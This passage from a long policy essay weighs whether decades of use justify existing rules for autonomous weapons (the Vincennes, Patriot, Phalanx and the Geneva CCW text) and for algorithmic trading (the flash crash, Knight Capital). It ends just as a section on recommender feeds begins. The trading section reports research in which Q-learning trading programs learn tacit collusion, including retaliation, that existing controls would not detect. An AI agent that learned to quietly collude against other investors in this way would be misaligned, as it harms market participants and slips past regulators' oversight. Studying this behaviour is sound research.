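The exempt category has also grown. In 2015 Scharre and Horowitz thought that perhaps the most important limit on supervised defences was that the operators were on the same ship or base and could switch off a faulty weapon by hand. The 2012 directive required this, but the 2023 version dropped the requirement, so the Pentagon can now put such a weapon on an uncrewed vessel without special approval. A distant operator can still stop it, but only while the communications link works. The good record of crewed defences is therefore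 weaker evidence for exempting uncrewed ones.

Outsiders know little about how demanding the senior review is. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense, a news site, that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. Either no proposed weapon had met the criteria for review, or the deputy secretary of defense had waived it, which the directive allows in cases of urgent military need. The department has said little since about how it applies the rules to specific weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

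Some of these details may since have changed. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year, so that it keeps pace with AI. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes this as tying the policy to "a moving technological baseline". A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary about the risks of a rapid update, and asked what would protect troops and allies if it shortened testing or limited commanders' judgement over the use of force. Annual reviews could also tighten the rules, for example after an accident. That will depend on whether the reviewers compare each version with the previous one or with the original.

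### The argument from decades of use

International humanitarian law, the law that governs how armies fight, already applies to every weapon. It requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, to avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain, and to take precautions. Governments that oppose a treaty on autonomous weapons argue that these rules are enough.

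The United States cites past practice to support this position. In *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, submitted to a British parliamentary inquiry in 2023, Watts quotes an American statement to the United Nations that there has been "substantial State practice" in using autonomous functions in weapons for decades. The argument is that if armies have lawfully used homing missiles and automatic defences for that long, autonomy in itself does not call for new law.

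Russia relies more on the law's generality. At a meeting in September 2026, its delegate said that humanitarian law fully applies to weapons that use AI and that Russia saw no convincing argument for further limits (UN transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). The delegate accepted that human control is important but wanted each state to decide how to exercise it. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues more narrowly that the duty to distinguish civilians from soldiers limits when and where armies may use autonomous weapons, but cannot justify a blanket ban on existing or near-future ones.

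The record of automatic weapons is good evidence only about conditions like those in which they have been used. Sari (2026) points out in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that automatic systems have so far been used mostly against enemy missiles and military aircraft in places with few civilians. One such system is the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that entered service on American warships in 1980. More than twenty other countries have adopted it.

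A hypothetical example shows why the setting matters. Suppose a sensor mistakes one in every 1,000 harmless objects for a target. A ship far out at sea might meet 50 harmless objects a month, so we would expect about one mistake every 20 months. In a city where the same sensor sees 100,000 civilian vehicles a month, we would expect 100 mistakes a month. A commander who had seen the sensor make almost no mistakes in 20 months at sea would therefore know little about how it would perform in the city.

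A supporter of the American position can reply that using such a weapon in a city would already be illegal, since an attacker who expects 100 mistakes is not distinguishing civilians from soldiers. That is right if the commander knows the error rate. The law sets the result an attack must achieve, but a weapon's record over decades at sea can't show whether it will achieve that result on land. Even without a new treaty, armies would need evidence from the new setting.

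### The lower norm that Bode and Watts found

Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, studied the same history and concluded that it sets a bad precedent. They catalogued the automated and autonomous features of 28 air defence systems from around the world, using published sources such as manufacturers' marketing, defence ministries' fact sheets and news reports. They then examined in detail how people and machines worked together in four systems involved in disasters. Three of the systems were used to shoot down airliners: Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 over Iran in 2020. The fourth was the Patriot, whose crews shot down friendly military aircraft.

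Bode and Watts found that as machines took over more tasks, operators went from actively controlling the weapon to passively supervising it. An operator may have nothing to do for hours and then have seconds to judge whether a computer has identified an aircraft correctly. Bode and Watts call this role "minimal but impossibly complex". Militaries changed some tactics after the disasters, but did not reconsider whether to keep adding automation.

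They conclude that decades of this practice have created a shared sense of what is appropriate, which nobody has written down or debated. Under this unspoken norm, a person who could in theory stop the weapon counts as being in control. The norm could undermine a treaty requiring human control even if every state signed it, because a government could say that its air defence crews had always had such control and that the operator of a new weapon would have just as much.

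Bode and Watts argue that for control to be meaningful, operators need to understand how the system picks its targets, where it tends to go wrong, and what is happening around them. Operators also need to be able to question the machine's choice instead of trusting it too much. Bode and Watts want these conditions in international law, along with the possibility of calling off an attack.

### Iran Air 655 and the Patriot shootings

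On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. The crew was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time and mistook the airliner for an attacking fighter. Crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship, although the ship's Aegis system had correctly recorded that it was climbing. One explanation is that Aegis had given the airliner a new track number and reused the old one for a different aircraft that was descending, so anyone who looked up the old number would have read that aircraft's altitude. The captain decided to fire about seven minutes after the airliner took off.

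During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, an American Patriot battery's computer classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radar missile. British investigators found that the computer's criteria for such missiles were too broad for the conditions in Iraq. The Tornado's identification signal was probably not working, and the battery had no link to the wider network that could have corrected the mistake. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, killing both airmen in the jet. Ten days later another Patriot missile hit an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

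These cases show that a person with the authority to stop an attack may be unable to use that authority well. Crew members on the *Vincennes* had correct data and misread it, and the Patriot crew had little means of checking the computer's output. A government therefore cannot show that a weapon is under control just by pointing to its operator.

The cases cannot show how often such mistakes happen, because Bode and Watts chose these systems for having failed. Even for a single war, the rate depends on what one counts. By the US Army's count, Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles during the 2003 invasion, so the two friendly aircraft they shot down made up 18% of their eleven targets. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions, so Patriots shot down one aircraft per 20,500 missions. The first rate is more relevant to someone deciding whether to trust a Patriot that is about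 to fire, and the second to a pilot deciding whether to fly.

The cases also don't show that people would have done better with less automation. In 1994 two American fighter pilots flew past a pair of American helicopters over northern Iraq to inspect them, mistook them for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing 26 people. The crew of the *Vincennes* might have spared the airliner if they had trusted the computer more. Bode and Watts could fairly answer that they blame the way people and machines work together, not the machine alone. But then better displays and training might solve part of the problem without a limit on autonomy.

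The claim about an unspoken norm is harder to test, because no document states the norm. Armies may also have accepted brief supervision for a reason that applies only to missile defence. A missile travelling at 300 metres per second covers its last three kilometres in ten seconds, and a crew that had to approve each shot could lose the ship. Accepting brief supervision there does not commit anyone to accepting it for a drone that hunts for vehicles, whose operator could usually take a minute to decide. The 2023 change to the American directive suggests that the worry is still reasonable, because the Pentagon extended an exemption that rested on close human supervision to weapons with nobody nearby, although it did so openly and in writing.

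### Setting limits before launch

Wood (2026) argues in *Autonomous and AI-Enabled Systems* that a person can control a weapon without watching it, by limiting in advance where, when and against what it may act. Wood also objects that some definitions of "meaningful human control" would ban autonomous weapons without saying so, because no weapon could meet them while operating autonomously.

Wood compares such a weapon with a thermostat. Someone who sets an office to 72°F controls the temperature without watching the heating. Wood also imagines a smarter thermostat that learns how warm its owner feels and adjusts the room to suit. One day the owner wears a thick sweater, the thermostat cools the room, and a visiting colleague with a medical condition falls ill. Wood says the owner still had control and is to blame for not considering the colleague. Wood calls systems like this "will-extending",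 because they carry out what a person has decided, and distinguishes them from "will-offloading" systems.

Wood's argument explains well why a soldier who fires a homing missile is responsible for the result, even though nobody can call the missile back. It also fits how armies limit air defences to certain areas and kinds of target. But it supports a method of control that applies to new weapons as much as to old ones, so the long use of existing weapons does not strengthen it. Wood also assumes that everyone acts in good faith.

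The argument becomes weaker the longer a weapon operates. A commander who fires a HARM has to predict what will happen over the next four and a half minutes, while one who launches a Harpy has to predict nearly three hours, in which a hospital convoy could stop beside the radar. Suppose there is a 1% chance in any five-minute period that something happens to make an attack unlawful. The chance of this happening during the flight is about 1% for the HARM and 1 − 0.99³² ≈ 28% for the Harpy. Limiting the search to a smaller area and a shorter time reduces the risk, but a weapon that can search only one hill for five minutes is close to a homing missile.

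The law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. Sari argues that this duty concerns the actual object attacked, not just its category. If the weapon finds the object after launch, nobody can have fully verified it beforehand. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes humanitarian law, holds that the operator must complete the verification before launch. If Sari is right, part of the verification has to happen after launch, done either by a person who stays in contact with the weapon or by the weapon itself.

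Wood reaches a different conclusion from Bode and Watts, but both approaches require people who understand the weapon and the place where they use it. They disagree about whether somebody must also be able to question the weapon's choice of a particular target at the time. A Harpy can meet Wood's requirements but not Bode and Watts's. The captain of the *Vincennes* could question every target, but he still gave the order that brought down the airliner.

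### What the Geneva text covers

States have discussed these weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular weapons such as blinding lasers. A Group of Governmental Experts worked from 2024 to 2026 on elements for a possible agreement. Its December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), covers combinations of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage" targets without an operator taking part in those steps. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, the chair had restored the word "identify" and added a sub-paragraph under which a weapon is not excluded just because a person has set the parameters of its targets. The draft also allowed for "the possible exclusion of certain types of systems", so states could still have exempted air defences by name.

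The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Paragraph 25 describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging ..." with deadly results, without an operator intervening. Before the adoption, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations, the chair recorded the group's understanding that these words refer to what a system can do, regardless of its design purpose or main function. The group had considered proposals based on design purpose and main function but had not adopted them.

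The chair also explained that a "specific group of targets" means a group that the people planning or carrying out an attack have picked out themselves, such as a particular formation. A system is still covered if people give it only a category and it selects which objects within that category to attack. This reading is close to the American definition of a specific target group. Nigeria had supported adding the word "specific" a few days earlier, according to another United Nations transcript.

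The table applies both sets of rules to four weapons. The American column is based on the 2023 directive, and the Geneva column is based on the chair's explanation, which is not part of the text.

| Weapon | Senior review in the US | Covered by paragraph 25? |
|---|---|---|
| Homing missile fired at a chosen aircraft | No, it is semi-autonomous | Probably not |
| Ship's gun in automatic mode, such as the Phalanx | No, if an operator supervises it and it defends against objects | Yes |
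| Loitering munition that searches for radars, such as the Harpy | Yes | Yes |
| Loitering munition whose operator approves each strike | No, if it has no autonomous mode | Only if it can also attack without approval |

Homing missiles are harder to classify than they seem. A missile that locks on after launch can attack any matching object in its view, so the crew relies on procedures to confine it to the chosen aircraft. The American directive allows for this because its test is what operators intend. Under the Geneva text, the test is what the weapon can do, so a strict reader could say that such a missile can select its own target. The chair's explanation of specific groups supports the opposite reading, since the crew chose the aircraft.

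The Phalanx meets the definition of an autonomous weapon because, once its crew switches on the automatic mode, it detects, tracks and fires at incoming objects that fit its criteria. The definition depends on what a weapon can do. The Phalanx therefore counts even though it shoots at missiles, which have nobody in them, because it can also hit a crewed aircraft.

The last row depends on software that outsiders can't inspect. The maker of the Switchblade 300, a loitering munition light enough for a backpack, says that an operator must approve each strike. Watts quotes company officials as saying that the technology for a fully autonomous Switchblade mission "pretty much exists today". UN investigators reported in 2021 that Turkish Kargu-2 drones used in Libya had been programmed to attack without a data link to their operator, which the manufacturer disputes. If a company can add autonomy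 with a software update, a weapon could come to meet the definition without any visible change.

The wording may also cover equipment other than weapons. Sari notes in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated". That would have excluded a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, since the battery can fire without it. The current wording, "operating together", is looser, so sensors that could contribute to an attack may now count as part of an autonomous weapon. Governments might then have to review the legality of equipment that nobody regards as a weapon.

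### What follows from being covered

Paragraph 25 would put long-serving ship defences in the same category as new AI weapons, which Scharre and Horowitz had warned against. The effect is much milder than they feared, because covered weapons are not automatically banned. The elements mostly restate existing law and add measures on human control, testing and training. A navy that has operated the Phalanx for decades should be able to show that its crews understand it and that it works predictably. The risk of accidentally covering old weapons is therefore a much stronger argument against a broad ban than against a broad duty to test.

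The ICRC has proposed real bans that would leave most existing systems unaffected. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asked states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, and to restrict the others to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars. The restriction would rule out attacking a civilian bus that soldiers are using for the day, because the bus may have returned to civilian use by the time the weapon strikes. The December draft contained a similar restriction, but a later draft dropped it.

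The Phalanx and the Harpy would both pass a rule based on the target, since one attacks missiles and aircraft and the other attacks military radars, but a drone that hunts for soldiers would fail. An old South Korean sentry gun for the border with North Korea might also fail, but published accounts disagree on whether it can fire without a person's approval. A rule based on the target therefore separates old weapons from the most feared new ones better than a rule based on autonomy does. It would not stop air defence systems from shooting down airliners, though, because a system designed to attack only military aircraft can still mistake an airliner for one.

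Governments disagree about how much the adopted text changes. Turkey joined the consensus but stated that references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards" and do not require constant human control in every phase of use. It also said that the text does not rule out autonomous functions within limits a person has authorised, which is close to Wood's position. Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch considers the text incomplete but sufficient to begin negotiating a treaty.

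The convention's member states did not agree on a mandate for a binding treaty at their Review Conference in November 2026. The convention works by consensus, and opposition from the United States, Russia and others blocked the mandate, according to the legal news service JURIST. The conference instead gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. States will decide only afterwards whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Until the drafting ends, governments can keep using their own definitions, and existing weapons remain the main precedent for human control.

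### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Militaries already hold much of the relevant evidence. Their records could show how often crews use automatic modes, how often they overrule the computer and how often they are right to do so. Published sources can't replace these records. Watts concedes that outsiders generally can't verify what an operator did to authorise a strike, and so can't tell whether a system worked autonomously. A bill in the US Congress would require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. That would help, but readers would also need the number of engagements and near misses to interpret the number of incidents, as the two rates for the Patriot show.

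Researchers could test whether supervision works by showing trained crews 200 aircraft in a simulator, setting the computer to misidentify 20 of them, and varying the time crews have to respond. If crews caught 18 of the 20 errors with a minute to decide but only 4 with ten seconds, Bode and Watts would be right about the fastest systems, but slower weapons could still have meaningful supervision. If crews missed most of the errors even with a minute, an operator's presence would be poor evidence of human control over any of these weapons.

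A second trial could compare supervision with limits set in advance. Two groups would send the same simulated weapon into the same area for the same length of time, but only one group could watch and intervene. If the groups made equally few wrongful attacks, the result would support Wood. The trial would have to include both open sea and busy places with civilians, and both short and long missions, because Wood's method is most doubtful where conditions change after launch.

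To test the claim that air defences lowered the norm for human supervision, historians could compare training manuals and approval rules for successive air defence systems. They could also check whether armies later applied the same standard to weapons whose operators had more time to decide. If armies applied it only to missile defence, the precedent would be much less worrying.

Kirsten Gillibrand, a senator behind parts of the American bill, says that lethal decisions "require a conscience, not just an algorithm". Someone who holds this view would reject a machine that selects people to kill even if it made fewer mistakes than soldiers do. The objection is weak against a gun that shoots down missiles, so evidence about errors could do much more to settle the rules for air defences than for weapons that target people.

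## Whether controls built for trading algorithms are enough for newer AI

Exchanges record every order, so investigators can reconstruct a trading failure second by second. Regulators introduced many of today's controls on automated trading after such failures. Supporters of these controls expect them to work just as well on AI traders. Critics doubt that limits designed for malfunctioning software can deal with many firms relying on similar models, or with programs that learn not to compete with each other.

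### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Two American regulators investigated the crash together: the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares. According to their account, quoted in *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion at 2:32 p.m. in New York. An E-mini is a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The fund's program aimed to sell at 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, whatever the price.

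High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of these contracts and quickly sold them again. In 14 seconds shortly after 2:45 p.m., they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. This trading still counted as volume, so it allowed the fund's program to sell faster. If 20,000 contracts were traded in a minute, the program's sales target would be 1,800. If traders doubled the volume by trading the same contracts among themselves, the target would rise to 3,600, although no new buyers had arrived.

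By 2:45:28 p.m. the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and less than 1% of the morning's buy orders remained. The exchange's software then paused E-mini trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon after it resumed. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, says the pause gave traders time to enter new orders. CME has an interest in praising its own safeguard, but the timing of the recovery supports its account.

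Individual shares kept falling. The New York Stock Exchange had slowed trading in some of them, but according to CME Group, orders went to other venues that did not coordinate with the exchange. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture traded at one cent at 2:47:54 p.m. Over 20 minutes, investors made more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40 p.m. Most prices had returned to normal by 3:08 p.m.

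People still disagree about the cause. The data company Nanex argued that the fund's program never sent orders that would execute immediately, but later research found that half its orders were of that kind. In 2015 American authorities accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the crash by "spoofing", or placing orders he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty to spoofing the following year, though some economists doubt that it could have caused the crash.

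Kirilenko and colleagues studied every account that traded E-minis that day. High-frequency traders responded to price changes during the crash much as they had on the previous three days. Together with other short-term traders, they never held more than 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of what the fund wanted to sell. An inspector testing one of their programs for unusual behaviour might therefore have found nothing wrong. The danger came from how ordinary programs reacted to a very large seller and to each other.

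### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million because of code it had stopped using nine years earlier. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened.

Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. An old router function called Power Peg counted the shares bought or sold so that it would stop when an order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 engineers moved the counter without testing whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012 a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed one. The new code reused the signal that had once switched on Power Peg.

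When the market opened at 9:30 a.m., the eighth server began sending orders without stopping. Within 45 minutes, 212 customer orders had led to four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold short another $3.15 billion. The account that collected these positions had a $2 million limit, but the software didn't stop orders when the account exceeded it. Staff made things worse by removing the new code from the seven working servers, which activated Power Peg there too.

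Knight had received warnings. Its systems sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened. It had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when a trading desk mistakenly used test data in live trading. Knight fixed that fault without checking whether its other systems could send bad orders, and the SEC criticised it for preventing only "the exact problem at hand" from recurring.

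### The controls that came out of these failures

| Control | Introduced | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| US pauses for single stocks | 2010 | Exchanges pause trading after a 10% price move within five minutes |
| US market access rule | Adopted 2010, in force from 2011 | Brokers block erroneous orders and orders above preset limits on credit or capital |
| US price bands ("limit up–limit down") | 2013 | Exchanges reject trades too far from the recent average price, and pause if the price stays at the edge |
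| Regulation SCI (US) | Adopted 2014 | Exchanges and other important market operators test their systems, plan for failures and report incidents |
| RTS 6 (EU) | 2018 | Trading firms test algorithms before use, limit order prices and sizes, and keep a "kill" function that cancels all open orders at once |

The flash crash led directly to the single-stock pauses. The SEC was working on them with the exchanges within weeks, before it had established what caused the crash. Kiplinger's *Lessons from the May 6 Flash Crash* describes their 10% trigger. A rule that applies to every exchange also addresses the problem of orders moving to whichever venue is still open.

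The market access rule was already in force when Knight failed and required the right protection, but it did not prevent the loss. Brokers had to block duplicate orders and orders beyond their capital limits, and Knight's router could do neither. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule. The fine was less than 3% of what the firm had already lost, so the loss was probably a much stronger warning to other brokers.

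European rules became more precise over time. In 2012 the EU's securities regulator, ESMA, told firms to monitor their algorithms in "real time" without clearly defining the term. Markets Media quotes a software specialist as saying that some firms thought checking the next day was close enough. The later RTS 6 rules require alerts within five seconds. Firms must also test each year whether their systems can handle twice their busiest message traffic of the previous six months.

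These controls can also cause problems. On 24 August 2015, the price bands triggered 1,278 pauses in 471 American shares and funds. Some funds' prices fell far below the value of the shares they held, partly because traders could not buy and sell those shares normally. During the 2010 crash, many firms' safety checks switched off their trading programs, which protected each firm but left fewer buyers in the market. A kill switch can have the same effect.

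### The case for relying on existing rules

A limit on order size works the same way whether a person, a fixed formula or a neural network produced the order. If a modern AI system had made Knight's four million trades, a functioning capital limit would have stopped them just as quickly. This is the best argument that technology-neutral rules already cover AI traders, and some regulators accept it. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority said in September 2025 that it did not plan extra rules for AI and would rely on existing ones. FINRA, which oversees American brokers, took a similar position in its annual oversight report that December.

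Neutral wording also saves regulators from deciding what counts as AI, a question the EU struggled with over logistic regression. But a rule can apply to an AI system without covering every harm the system causes. Regulation SCI, for example, does not generally apply to brokers, whatever software they use. The SEC proposed extending it to the largest brokers in 2023 but withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

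The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader argument of this kind in *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025). They regard AI as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and they expect its large economic effects to take decades. Earlier technologies, such as electricity and the internet, also changed society slowly enough for institutions to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor would control AI with auditing, monitoring, fail-safes and circuit breakers, and by giving each system only the access it needs. Many of these methods are familiar from trading.

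The journalist Derek Thompson summarises part of their argument as the claim that new technologies normally go through a period of "safety chaos" before regulation catches up. Trading fits that pattern well, since regulators tightened the rules after each failure. The losses were small enough for markets to recover, and Knight's shareholders bore most of the cost of its mistake. The pattern is less reassuring if the first failure could be much larger, because regulators would then learn from it too late.

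*AI is Not Normal Technology*, by the blogger oliviahelens, argues that gradual effects would not make AI a "normal" technology. The objection also applies to trading, because banks may adopt AI slowly and still end up depending on the same few models. Slow adoption gives regulators time to notice this, but only if they collect information about which models firms use.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since put more emphasis on reform. In a Knight First Amendment Institute essay of May 2026, they argue for spreading defences across society instead of relying on a single point of control, such as restricting who can obtain powerful models. The flash crash only partly supports this argument. American share trading already had many exchanges with their own safeguards, but the safeguards worked badly because they were not coordinated.

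Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly but think organisations will change more slowly, and that this will limit the pace of AI's effects. They call institutions a source of stability that needs "serious reforms", and criticise people who treat existing rules and organisations as fixed. They also say that resilience must become central to managing AI risks. Citing their work to defend today's trading rules exactly as they stand therefore leaves out their call for reform.

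### Many firms relying on similar models

Most controls on trading firms apply to one firm at a time, so they can miss the danger of many firms acting together. Suppose that 20 firms each have a 5% chance of selling heavily on a bad day. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least ten sell heavily on the same day is about one in 90 million. If they all follow the same model, the chance is 5%. Each firm's own tests would give the same result in both cases.

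Limits on individual firms don't solve this. If each of the 20 firms may sell $200 million of futures, together they can sell $4 billion without exceeding their limits. The mutual fund planned to sell about that much in 2010.

In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that AI-based trading could lead firms to take increasingly correlated positions and act alike in a crisis, which would amplify the shock. According to Lawfare, Gary Gensler, who chaired the SEC until January 2025, expects people to look back on a future crisis, perhaps in the late 2020s, and find that everyone had relied on "one data aggregator or one model".

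Lawfare describes the 2010 crash as a near-example of this, and an expert quoted by the LSE blames "a lot of algorithms with similar settings" that triggered each other. The official account supports the idea that programs triggered each other, but contains less about whether they were similar. The fund's program sold steadily whatever the price, while the high-frequency programs bought and sold within seconds. Very different programs can therefore cause a crash together, so making firms use a wider variety of models would not remove the risk.

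The crash of October 1987 is a better precedent. Many large investors used "portfolio insurance", a strategy of selling index futures as share prices fell. Their selling pushed prices down further, which led them to sell more. American shares fell by more than a fifth in a day, and exchanges introduced the first market-wide circuit breakers the following year. Correlated selling by computer-guided investors is therefore an old problem, and regulators designed circuit breakers, one of the main controls, partly to deal with it.

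The five-second trading pause during the 2010 flash crash supports the case for existing rules, but a circuit breaker only gives traders time to reconsider. That pause was long enough because some traders were willing to buy at the lower price. If most traders consulted the same model during a pause and its output favoured selling, prices would fall again when trading resumed. A longer pause would help only if someone used it to reach a different judgement. Some markets also have no mechanism for pausing all trading at once. In October 2016 the pound fell by about 9% against the dollar within minutes, mostly in currency trading that no single exchange could stop.

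Regulation may even make firms more alike. If a regulator required every trading model to pass the same expensive test, smaller firms might all buy the same model that had already passed. Each firm would be using a well-tested model, but the market would be more exposed to any mistake in it.

### Programs that learn not to compete

Computer-run traders can also learn to keep their profits high without communicating. Dou, Goldstein and Ji tested this in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), using a simulated market based on Albert Kyle's 1985 model. In each round, informed traders see a private signal about an asset's value and decide how much to buy or sell. Other people trade for unrelated reasons, which adds noise to the price. A trader who buys a lot pushes the price up and reveals what it knows. The informed traders would therefore earn most as a group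 if they all traded cautiously, but each could earn more by trading aggressively while the others held back.

The experiment replaced these traders with programs that use Q-learning, a simple form of learning by trial and error. Each program keeps an estimate of how much profit every possible trade will bring in each situation, and updates it after trading:

new estimate = (1 − *α*) × old estimate + *α* × (profit + *ρ* × best estimate for the next situation)

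Here *α* sets how quickly each program learns, and *ρ* sets how much weight it gives future profit. The programs usually choose the trade with the highest estimate but sometimes try another. Nobody tells them to cooperate, and they cannot send each other messages.

The programs still made more profit than competing traders would. Dou and colleagues found two ways this happens, and an invented example can illustrate both. Suppose two traders earn $6 each per round if both are cautious and $4 each if both are aggressive. If only one is aggressive, it averages $10 and the other averages $2.

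The programs may learn to punish aggression. A trader that turns aggressive gains an extra $4 in that round. If the other trader responds aggressively for the next three rounds, both earn $4 a round instead of $6, so the first trader loses $6 and would have done better to stay cautious. Punishment works only if a program can detect aggressive trading from the price. Dou and colleagues found this behavior when there was little noise and many of the other investors paid little attention to information about the asset's value.

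In other conditions, the programs stay cautious because they learn badly. Suppose the aggressive trader's average of $10 comes from an equal chance of gaining $30 or losing $10. A program that tries this three times has a one-in-eight chance of losing every time. It may then stop trying and never find out that the trade is profitable on average. A lucky result doesn't cause the same problem, because the program keeps making the trade and corrects its estimate. If both programs give up on aggressive trades this way, each earns $6 without threatening the other. An earlier version of the paper by Dou and colleagues attributes the overall result to "both artificial intelligence and stupidity".

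Other investors pay for these profits. Prices reflect less of what informed traders know, and trading without moving the price can become harder. Yet none of the controls in the table would take effect, because cautious traders send smaller orders than competitive ones and so don't exceed size limits, trigger price bands or give anyone a reason to use a kill switch. Competition law may not help either. Knowledge at Wharton, published by the business school where two of the researchers work, quotes their warning that traders can profit this way without the explicit coordination that breaks antitrust rules.

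Aaron Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion", asking how traders can have a secret agreement if there is no agreement, communication or intent. That is a reasonable objection to calling the programs wrongdoers, and a court might well agree. But investors get the same worse prices whatever the behaviour is called, so a regulator would still have a reason to look for it.

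A more serious doubt is whether the result would hold in a real market, where another firm could enter with an aggressive program and take some of the extra profit. Hao Yang (2025), who discussed the paper at a finance workshop, points out that it examines the programs' behaviour after their learning has stabilised. Real markets may change before that happens, and firms often replace their models. The experiment therefore shows that learning traders can reach this outcome, but not how often they do.

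### Data and stress tests that could settle it

The record of existing controls is not enough to judge whether they will work for newer AI. The controls wouldn't detect programs that avoid competing with each other, and markets haven't yet been through a crisis in which most large firms relied on the same few AI models.

Regulators could begin by finding out which firms use which model. European firms already have to identify the algorithm behind an order in their records, but regulators cannot tell from a firm's own identifier whether its competitors bought the same underlying model. If firms also recorded the supplier and version, regulators could check whether users of one model tend to sell at the same moment. They would need to compare those users with other firms that hold similar investments, because bad news can give everyone a good reason to sell.

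A stress test could run many firms' models in one simulated market. In January 2026 a committee of British MPs called for stress tests specific to AI and criticised the authorities for waiting to see what happened. The Bank of England has already run a similar exercise, which ended in 2024. About 50 financial firms described how they would respond to a market shock, then reconsidered once they knew how the others' responses would affect the market. A test for AI would use the firms' models as well as managers' descriptions.

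The testers would run each model alone, then run them all together, with and without circuit breakers. Suppose 20 models each push the price down by 0.2% when tested alone. If their effects added up, the price would fall by 4%. A fall of 15% in the joint test would mean that the models were reacting to each other, and that testing firms separately had missed most of the danger. The old rules would have passed if buyers returned after a pause. If prices kept falling after every pause, regulators would need another control, such as a limit on how many large firms may depend on one model.

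Testers could look for learned collusion by letting firms' programs trade against each other until their behaviour settled, then forcing one to trade aggressively for a few rounds. If the others retaliated and later went back to trading cautiously, they would have learned to punish competition. If they did not react but still earned unusually high profits, bad learning would be the more likely explanation. A firm could fix bad learning by making its program retry trades it had abandoned, but this might do little to change programs that had learned to retaliate.

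## Whether the long use of recommendation algorithms shows that they are acceptable

Billions of people use ranked feeds, many of them every day for years. Companies can cite this as evidence that the public accepts recommender systems, but it is weak evidence that people accept any gradual harm from them. If a feed makes people slightly angrier or more anxious over several years, they may never connect the change with the feed.

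### How ranked feeds became ordinary products

When Facebook introduced its News Feed in 2006, hundreds of thousands of users joined a Facebook group to protest it, mainly because it announced their activity to all their friends. The company added privacy settings and kept the feed, and the protest faded. Users complained again in 2016, when Twitter and Instagram began to order posts by predicted interest instead of by time, and both companies kept the ranking. No regulator had to approve any of these changes.

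The systems called feeds have also changed greatly. The 2006 version listed what a user's friends had done. Many feeds today consist largely of strangers' posts, which machine-learning models pick from millions of candidates. The twenty-year record of feeds is therefore a series of short records for different systems.

Heavy use also doesn't prove that people are glad a product exists. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), the economist Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked more than 1,000 American college students how much money they would want in return for leaving TikTok for four weeks. Students wanted $59 on average if everyone else stayed. But they would have paid $28 on average to have all the students at their university leave, themselves included. For Instagram, the figures were $47 and $10. Many students apparently used the apps because others did, and would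 have preferred that the apps not exist. Chauncey Starr's method, which infers acceptance from behaviour, would still count these students as accepting the apps.

### A high-risk listing that did not survive

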